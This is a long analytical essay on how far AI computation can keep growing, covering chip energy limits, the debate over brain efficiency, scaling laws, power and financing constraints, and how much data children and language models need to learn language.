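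To allow for uncertainty, Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so chips of this type could improve about 207-fold. This estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, which gives a range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

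This estimate could be too high for the work that AI chips actually do, because it covers the wires inside an arithmetic unit but not the much longer ones to main memory. A chip that often had to fetch data would fall well short of it. The estimate could also be too low, because Ho and colleagues deliberately left out technologies that might do better, including light signals, analogue circuits and chips that compute inside their memory.

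They also left out reversible computing, which could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit. The limit applies only when a computer loses information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate outputs enough extra bits to recover the inputs. Once the computer has the answer, it can run its intermediate steps backwards to clear its memory without losing information, and recover most of the energy it used.

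The extra bits take up space, and the backward steps take time. In a summary of his views for *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell says that errors are also a problem. A conventional chip restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which removes small disturbances before they accumulate. A reversible chip has to let them build up or spend energy correcting them. Reversible computing means that the Landauer limit is not an absolute ceiling on computation, but it is not a reason to expect much better chips in the next few years.

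### Whether the brain is near the limit

Cannell argued in 2022 that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the most efficient conventional computer possible. If he is right, engineers will have made most of the possible efficiency gains by the time their hardware matches the brain. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is six orders of magnitude from the limit, which would allow hardware to become a million times more efficient after matching it.

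Cannell starts from the energy of a reliable bit, which he puts at about one electronvolt (eV), or 50 times the Landauer limit. A synapse also has to multiply an incoming signal by its own strength. It does this in analogue form, using many charged particles so that random noise averages out. Cannell estimates that an analogue multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second, as Carlsmith estimates, the multiplications would take between 0.01 and 1 watt. Cannell adds perhaps another watt for moving signals along the brain's wiring. The total is about a tenth of the power the brain uses.

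One participant in the discussion doubted this because a single spike releases about 10,000 molecules at a synapse and sends thousands of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, all of which the cell must then use energy to pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse also has to store its strength and adjust it as the brain learns, and that the large number of particles provides the necessary precision. His answer depends on how much precision a brain needs, which nobody has measured well.

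The most direct reply was *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 post by an author using the name DaemonicSigil. It disputes three of Cannell's assumptions:

- **Reliability.** A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but the laws of physics don't require a computer to turn all of that energy into heat. It can recover everything except the Landauer energy.
- **Analogue arithmetic.** A computer can multiply digitally instead. By DaemonicSigil's calculation, the minimum for two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure.
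- **Wires.** Moving a bit is not the same as erasing it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose all of the barrier energy, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. On the first two points, he and DaemonicSigil were mostly discussing different limits. DaemonicSigil is right about thermodynamics, but no existing AI chip recovers its energy the way the post describes.

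The disagreement about wires was more fundamental, because Cannell had derived a minimum energy for sending a bit even through conventional ones. He treated a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit from the one before and uses at least the Landauer energy to do so. A millimetre of wire has a million such segments, and Cannell put the minimum at about 10 fJ per bit per millimetre.

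The prize contest for checking Cannell's claims drew more than a hundred comments, and the organiser gave $150 each to four winners, including DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Erdil. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Byrnes objected that a wire on a chip does not behave like a chain of separate bits. A signal crosses a wire a tenth of a millimetre long in about a trillionth of a second, but the voltage takes roughly a hundred times longer to rise. The voltage therefore rises along the whole wire together, and no segment has to erase an old value and copy a new one.

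A winning entry tested Cannell's supposed minimum against 100 metres of thick coaxial cable, the kind that connects radio antennas, carrying a one-watt signal. About 0.9 watts turn into heat along the way, and the cable can carry at most about 160 billion bits a second. At that rate, the loss is about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of that minimum.

The contest did not formally settle who was right, because the organiser, a self-described layman, judged entries on whether they brought in new technical arguments. But the organiser, who had given a talk presenting Cannell's views, now considered Cannell's model of wires "likely invalid". The cable example is strong evidence that 10 fJ per millimetre is not a law of physics. It does not show that chips can do much better in practice, since they have no room for thick cables. Wires on real chips use 10 to 100 fJ per bit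 per millimetre for engineering reasons.

Cannell's conclusion could still be roughly right even though his argument about wires is wrong. Ho and colleagues' limit does not rely on that argument, and how it compares with the brain depends more on uncertainty about the brain than on uncertainty about chips. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, and the limit for conventional chips is about 100 times higher. If the brain does 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the difference is tenfold, as Cannell argued. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the brain is already at the limit, but at Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, chips could become almost 1,000 times more efficient than the brain.

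Even if the brain is close to the limit, a machine can use far more power than a brain. Cannell himself calculated that 5 trillion watts, his upper bound on the world's power production, could run 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kilowatts each. He and Byrnes agreed that chips would run out long before electricity did.

### Whether graphics processors have stopped improving

Dettmers reaches a similar conclusion from the recent history of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. He argues that their performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features engineers can add only once. His examples include shorter numbers (first 16 bits, then 8, then 4), tensor cores (circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at a time) and high-bandwidth memory, which sits very close to the processor. He wrote in December 2025 that the last generation of significant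 improvements had essentially arrived.

Using shorter numbers has made chips faster, but Dettmers is right that this improvement has almost run out. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, report that developers can now train and run large models with 4-bit numbers at close to 16-bit accuracy. The method relies on scaling factors, which stretch or shrink the range that the 16 values cover to fit the numbers being represented. Two more halvings would leave one-bit numbers, and Dettmers argues from his own research that going below 4 bits no longer brings a clear gain.

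He also argues, as Cannell does, that chips' capacity for arithmetic is outgrowing their supply of data. Processors keep data they will need soon in small stores called caches. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower, because their data is further from the circuits that use it. Smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic more than they shorten these distances, so designers already give most of a chip's area to memory. From the second generation of Google's AI chips to the seventh, peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, while memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold.

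Dan Fu replies that developers vastly underuse their chips. According to Together AI, Fu calculates that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 percent of their chips' rated FLOP/s, and that inference often uses less than 10 percent. Fu adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect what the newest chips could do.

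Using every available FLOP would make training five times faster, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would roughly double that. Together these gains are enough for the tenfold improvement Fu expects, but they can be made only once. Developers also can't recover all of the unused capacity, because chips are often idle while they wait for data, as Dettmers points out. Fu's figures show that AI systems can improve for some time without better chips, but not that chips will keep improving.

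### Prices and speeds

Price data contradict Dettmers's claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with its recent GB300 system. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, a unit that gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so the move to 4-bit arithmetic cannot explain most of the gain. Tensor cores explain some of the gain, and some of it came before 2018. But for Dettmers to be right about the date, nearly all of it would have to have come in the first two years.

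In a separate comparison that keeps the length of the numbers fixed, Epoch AI found that 16-bit performance has grown by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Tensor cores and shorter formats have provided further gains. Performance on 32-bit numbers has followed a similar trend over the long run, but recent progress has been much slower. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the 2022 H100 but more memory, does 6.7 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations a second, and the Blackwell Ultra of August 2025 does 8 × 10¹³. That is only 20 percent more in about three years. This is partly because Nvidia now designs its chips mainly for shorter numbers, but the slowdown still supports Dettmers's view that recent gains have come largely from specialised features.

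The next generation of chips is a better test of his prediction. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published the first results for its Vera Rubin system on MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long computers take to train standard models. Per chip, Vera Rubin was between 1.4 and 2 times as fast as the GB300 on seven tasks. With 1,024 chips each, the new system trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes and the old one in 8.03. These times are short because the benchmark trains a model only to a set standard, which takes far less time than developing one from scratch. The GB300 already had every feature on Dettmers's list, so this improvement did not require a new feature. Engineers can improve some of the listed features repeatedly, especially memory.

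The same results suggest that communication between chips is not yet a severe problem at this scale. When NVIDIA went from 256 Vera Rubin chips to 1,024, it achieved more than 97 percent of the ideal fourfold speed-up.

Inference has improved much more than training. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new system produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, at about a tenth of the cost per token. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives a best case of 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt when running coding agents.

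Fu pointed out that inference often uses less than a tenth of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so a system that moves data better can produce many times more tokens without doing each calculation more efficiently. This is how a 30-fold gain was possible in a year without transistors becoming 30 times more efficient. Dettmers still expected gains of this kind, calling improvements to whole racks of chips "critically important", but he expected them to run out in 2026 or 2027. The 2026 results show a large gain but don't show whether another will follow. FLOP/s alone is clearly a poor measure of such systems, and in November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also takes account of memory and communication between chips, according to its *Our latest work*.

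### How long efficiency can keep improving

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which covers data up to 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year. If that rate continued, chips would reach the full 207-fold improvement over the H100 around 2038, about 16 years after the H100's release. The low and high ends of Ho and colleagues' range would put the date at about 2033 or 2043. Reaching Forethought's version of the Landauer limit would take about 44 years and require very different technology.

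Chips may also be further from the limit than a factor of 207. Nvidia's B300 does about 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, and the limit Ho and colleagues calculate for 4-bit operations is 470 times higher. This gap is larger because they assume that a 4-bit operation needs only a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, and real chips have not saved that much. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, closing the gap would take 18 years. The rate will probably fall as chips approach the limit, so these dates are more likely to be too early than too late.

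If chips stopped becoming more efficient, that would also limit how cheap computation could become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. Further savings would have to come from cheaper electricity or from software that needed fewer operations.

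## How long chips, electricity and money can keep growing

Developers can get more computation by buying more chips, even if the chips don't improve. By 2024 the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, much faster than chips were improving. The rest of the growth came from bigger budgets, more chips and more electricity, none of which can grow that fast forever. How much a slowdown would matter depends on how much each increase in computation improves a model.

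### What more computation buys

Researchers describe this gain with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a network's error falls as computation, parameters and data grow. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 50 percent, the error is 0.69, and if it was 1 percent, the error is 4.6. Scaling laws use the average of this error over a large amount of text.

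In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that this error falls in a regular way as models grow. They advised a developer with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with the formula

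L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the average error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from too little training. A, B, α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data.

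Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The exponents α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the formula that the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters therefore hardly changes as the budget grows. For this reason, Hoffmann and colleagues advised developers to increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion. They tested this advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It beat Gopher, which used the same amount of computation but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

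The advice was sound, but the published numbers in the formula were not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. Their own fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

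For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, this gives

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Only the last two terms, which total about 0.157, can be reduced. To halve them, a developer needs 2^(1/0.3478), or 7.3, times as many parameters and 2^(1/0.3658), or 6.7, times as many tokens. Computation is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so it increases about 49-fold. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents, the factors are 7.7 and 11.4, and computation increases 88-fold.

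Dettmers's slogan that linear progress needs exponential resources is therefore right about the computation needed to reduce error. Each halving of the reducible error takes 49 times as much computation, so three halvings take more than 100,000 times as much. But developers' resources have grown exponentially. If their computation grew fourfold a year, they could halve the reducible error every 2.8 years. The formula also assumes a fixed training method, and a better method can reach the same error with less computation.

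A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post about the future of scaling, suggests that models keep improving after reading trillions of tokens because the world contains a huge number of individually rare things. A model may still not have reliably learned something that comes up once in a hundred billion tokens. Once it has, it still has to learn things that come up once in a trillion.

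This also helps explain why the error on text is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. Halving Chinchilla's reducible error would lower its total error by only 4 percent, because most of the total is unavoidable. A small change in average error can accompany a large change in ability. The refitted formula predicts that Chinchilla's error is little more than 1 percent lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher.

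The formula also leaves out much of what developers now do. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further to solve problems and let it reason at length before answering. Neither step necessarily makes it better at predicting what people write. So we can use the formula to predict the resources needed to reach a lower error, but not how low the error must be before a model can, say, run a laboratory.

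### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For power and chips, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share one company could get for a single run, and the largest run that share would allow. It assumed a run lasts two to nine months.

The power calculation starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Counting cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as many. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by then. It expected another factor of two from shorter numbers and a factor of three from longer training runs. Together these divide the power required by 24:

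27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

That is about 6 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). It is only 0.5 percent of US generating capacity, but even the factories that use the most power, such as aluminium smelters, draw about 1 GW. Epoch AI thought a single campus could get up to 5 GW by 2030. A company that spread a run over several sites could use more. To estimate how much more, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with about 30 GW of the total for AI. If the largest company had a third of that 30 GW and devoted 80 percent of its share to one run, it could use about 8 GW.

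The main worries about chips were the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. Epoch AI's central estimate was that chips equivalent to 100 million H100s would be available for training, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The third constraint, the latency wall, is the minimum time a training run of a given size takes. The training program has to finish one batch of text before it can start the next, and within each batch the network's layers have to run in order. If each batch took at least one second, a nine-month run could process fewer than 24 million batches, however many chips the developer owned. Developers can fit more text into a run by making each batch larger, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves the model less and less. Larger models also need more batches.

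| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Latency wall | (does not depend on supply) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Estimates for the fourth constraint, a shortage of training data, had the widest range. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that developers would run short of power first and chips second. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. GPT-4 itself was about the same size of jump from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text.

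Under the two versions of the scaling law, 10,000 times the computation would cut the reducible error to between a fifth and a quarter of its original value. This is a long extrapolation, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters. Epoch AI's study considered only what was technically feasible, not whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

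### Growth up to late 2026

Electricity for AI has grown faster than the study expected. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW by the end of 2025, as much as New York State uses at its peak. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If electrical capacity is divided the same way, US data centres had more than 20 GW by the end of 2025, over two-thirds of what the study projected for 2030.

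Since mid-2024 the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3 times a year), and its computing capacity has doubled every seven (3.3 times a year). These rates imply that computation per watt rose by about 43 percent a year, close to the long-run trend in chip efficiency. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Its successor, Colossus 2, was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and in November Epoch AI described it as the world's largest.

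The world's supply of new AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest sites are. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, it grew by a factor of about six a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

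The 2030 run still looks feasible at this slower rate. By the study's ratio of chips to computation, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take the equivalent of about 22 million H100s, slightly more than the world had bought by the end of 2025. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it devoted a third of its chips to one run, it would need 39 times as many as it had. If its stock of chips grew 2.5 times a year, it would have enough in four years, at the end of 2029. At its recent rate of fourfold a year, that would take about two and a half years.

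In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW of power, a range that includes the earlier study's 6 GW. OpenAI's Stargate project alone should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but that capacity is spread over seven sites, and only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

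Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the equipment for a training run of 4 to 16 GW would cost $200 billion to $800 billion. A company could use the equipment for other work afterwards, but would need the money up front.

### Why growth may slow after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* bases its argument on this rising cost. It compares the systems that trained leading models in 2022 and 2024 with one that OpenAI was due to have in Abilene, Texas, in 2026:

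- 2022: about 24,000 A100 chips, performing 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- 2024: about 100,000 H100 chips, performing 10²⁰ FLOP/s, at a cost of $4 billion to $5 billion
- 2026: 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, performing 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion

The computing power of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Much of this growth came from spending, which rose 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. If spending kept rising at that rate, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the post, $140 billion is just about plausible, but $770 billion is impossible unless AI has become far more valuable by 2030.

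Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Systems in 2028 would have about 2,000 times the computing power of those in 2022. At 1.4-fold growth a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

One commenter pointed out that chip makers' profits account for much of the price of a data centre and would shrink if spending stopped growing. The reply was that removing up to 60 percent of the total cost would save less than three of the 22 years. The same commenter estimated that chip factories would keep expanding even if investment grew more slowly, so computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Another commenter expected AI progress to lag behind construction, because researchers need time to learn to use each new system. If construction slowed sharply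 by 2029, the effect on AI might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032.

The post's figure for 2026 has held up well. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the Abilene site to reach the equivalent of about a million H100s by November, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s. The post's figure for 2028 may be too high for any single site. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, about a quarter of the computing power the post assumes. Developers could make up the difference by combining sites or announcing bigger ones.

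Construction times are a separate reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre for them takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors unsure of their returns will want to see how one stage performs before they pay for the next, so longer stages slow growth. By this reasoning, the first trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

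Builders sometimes beat these times. The first Colossus took 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Spending has not slowed. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. However, Epoch AI expected the longest delays only when a company's investment reaches about $300 billion and requires new chip factories. No AI developer has reached that stage, so the prediction of the longest delays is still untested.

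### How much investors can pay

Leading developers have so far grown faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply.

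Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth from then on would require global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. This spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

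Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they could no longer pay for it out of current income. AI developers also have to commit to capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They lose money if they buy too much and lose customers if they buy too little, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In April, Anthropic had too little capacity, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

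Lenders have been willing to fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5 percent. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

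Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, but The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. They differ partly because they consider different amounts of money. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030. Meeting that demand would cost close to $7 trillion, about 140 times the debt in Epoch AI's example, and lenders who accept the smaller sum may well refuse the larger one. The guarantees also depend on companies that profit from the AI boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom would lose business just as it had to cover a customer's debts.

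### Dettmers's forecast after one year

On 10 December 2025, Dettmers published a forecast that scaling would last one or two more years. Almost a year later, companies are still adding computing capacity. The total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This was faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity because newer systems move data between memory and processors more efficiently.

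The one-year version of the forecast is wrong about physical scaling. For the two-year version to be right, growth would have to end during 2027. Epoch AI's June list includes three sites due to set new records between October 2027 and January 2028, each with the equivalent of 2 million to 3.7 million H100s. Such projects often run late, but for growth to stop by the end of 2027, companies would have to abandon sites they have already begun to build.

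However, after Colossus 2 in July 2026, no site on the list was due to set a new record for 15 months. Some of this gap comes from the method, since Epoch AI finds sites through satellite images and permits and cannot list projects that nobody has started. The gap could also be an early sign of the longer construction times that Epoch AI predicted.

Dettmers might reply that the number of data centers and chips matters less than whether bigger models are worth their cost. This is harder to check, because the leading companies no longer disclose how much computation they use in training, and Epoch AI has little data on their models after early 2025. Customers' willingness to pay is indirect evidence. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Better software and training methods account for some of that growth, so it does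 not show how much scale contributed. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that spending on AI had almost stopped producing useful improvements.

### Slower growth and an end to growth

A shortage of money or electricity usually slows growth without setting a maximum. The table shows how long two increases in computation would take at rates that appear in this debate: the 49-fold increase that halves a model's reducible error, and the 10,000-fold increase from GPT-4 to the hypothetical run of 2030.

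| Growth in computation each year | Basis for the rate | Time for a 49-fold increase | Time for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Largest training runs up to 2024 | 2.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | New AI chips sold since 2024 | 4.2 years | 10 years |
| 1.56-fold | Slower investment, with chip factories still expanding | 8.7 years | 21 years |
| 1.4-fold | Constant spending on steadily cheaper chips | 12 years | 27 years |

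Epoch AI expects the leading developers' growth in computing power to slow within a few years unless the economy changes dramatically, but it sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. A company with a constant budget can still add chips for years, replace old ones with better ones and train new models.

If annual spending stayed constant, the world's AI computing capacity would eventually level off. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion a year buys 20 GW of new capacity. If the equipment lasts five years, the total would settle at about 100 GW, more than three times what it was at the end of 2025. Roughly 40 percent of a data centre's power goes to the AI chips, which would be about 40 GW. Carlsmith's central estimate implies 100 to 1,000 watts per brain-equivalent, so those chips could match between 40 million and 400 million human brains. More efficient replacement chips would raise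 that number until they approached the limits of silicon.

The latency wall is closer to a true maximum, because more money or electricity would not remove it. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is only 15 times the size of the training run it considered feasible for 2030. Developers would reach that limit about two years later if training compute grew fourfold a year, or about eight years later if it grew 1.4-fold a year. They could raise the limit by connecting chips in a different arrangement, reducing communication delays or finding ways to learn from larger batches. The limit applies only to the size of a single training run, so it would not stop a company from running more copies of a finished model.

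## How much data brains and machines need to learn

More chips are of limited use to a developer who has run out of training text. Each year, web text grows by about 3 percent while training computation grows about fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a large language model. Some people conclude that machines lack something essential, and others that machines could learn far better than they do now.

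### Words heard and words read

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 24 trillion words, which is more than 240,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. A person who heard 7 million words a year would need more than 3 million years to hear that many. Other developers use training sets of a similar size. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens.

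The difference in computation is much smaller. Forethought puts a human lifetime's learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is what a brain would do in 30 years at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training it on text took about

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or nine human lifetimes. The largest training runs of 2025, at about 10²⁶ FLOP, took about a hundred.

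By these figures, a child's brain does about 10¹⁶ FLOP for every word the child hears, and DeepSeek's training run did about 4 × 10¹¹ for every word it processed, 25,000 times fewer. Most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language. Still, the figures raise the possibility that a learner can make up for having little data by computing more.

### What the word count leaves out

Children also learn by looking, touching and moving about, and how much data this adds depends on how one counts it. A 13-year-old has been awake for roughly 250 million seconds. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) treats a second of video as equivalent to about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, the child has seen the equivalent of 7.5 billion tokens, less than 1/4,000 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text. But the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit a billion bits a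 second, and a token takes about 17 bits to store. In raw bits, the child has taken in over 400 times as much data as the model.

Much of what the eye takes in is repetitive, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children born blind become fluent speakers, so sight can't explain most of the difference in how much language people and machines need. Sight may matter more for understanding how objects behave. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on language models and linguistics, accepts that a model's training text is poorer than a child's experience in everything except the number of words.

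Evolution also gives children a head start. In *Will scaling work?*, an imagined debate by Patel (2023), the believer in scaling argues that the human genome is a compressed record of hundreds of millions of years of training. But the genome's roughly 3 billion letters fit in 750 megabytes, while Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses store 50 terabytes. Genes can lay down the brain's general plan, its rules for learning and some inborn tendencies, but they cannot specify the strength of each synapse, and they contain no English vocabulary.

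The comparison also leaves out how much the model ends up knowing. The model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no 13-year-old can do. Comparing the two as learners requires training a model on the amount of language a child encounters and testing it on something children learn.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The text includes speech to children, storybooks, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. In the first contest, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words.

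One common test of grammar gives a model pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and counts how often it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 percent, and adults who pool their answers score 96 percent. Children's grammar resembles adults' by about age five, when they have heard some 50 million words.

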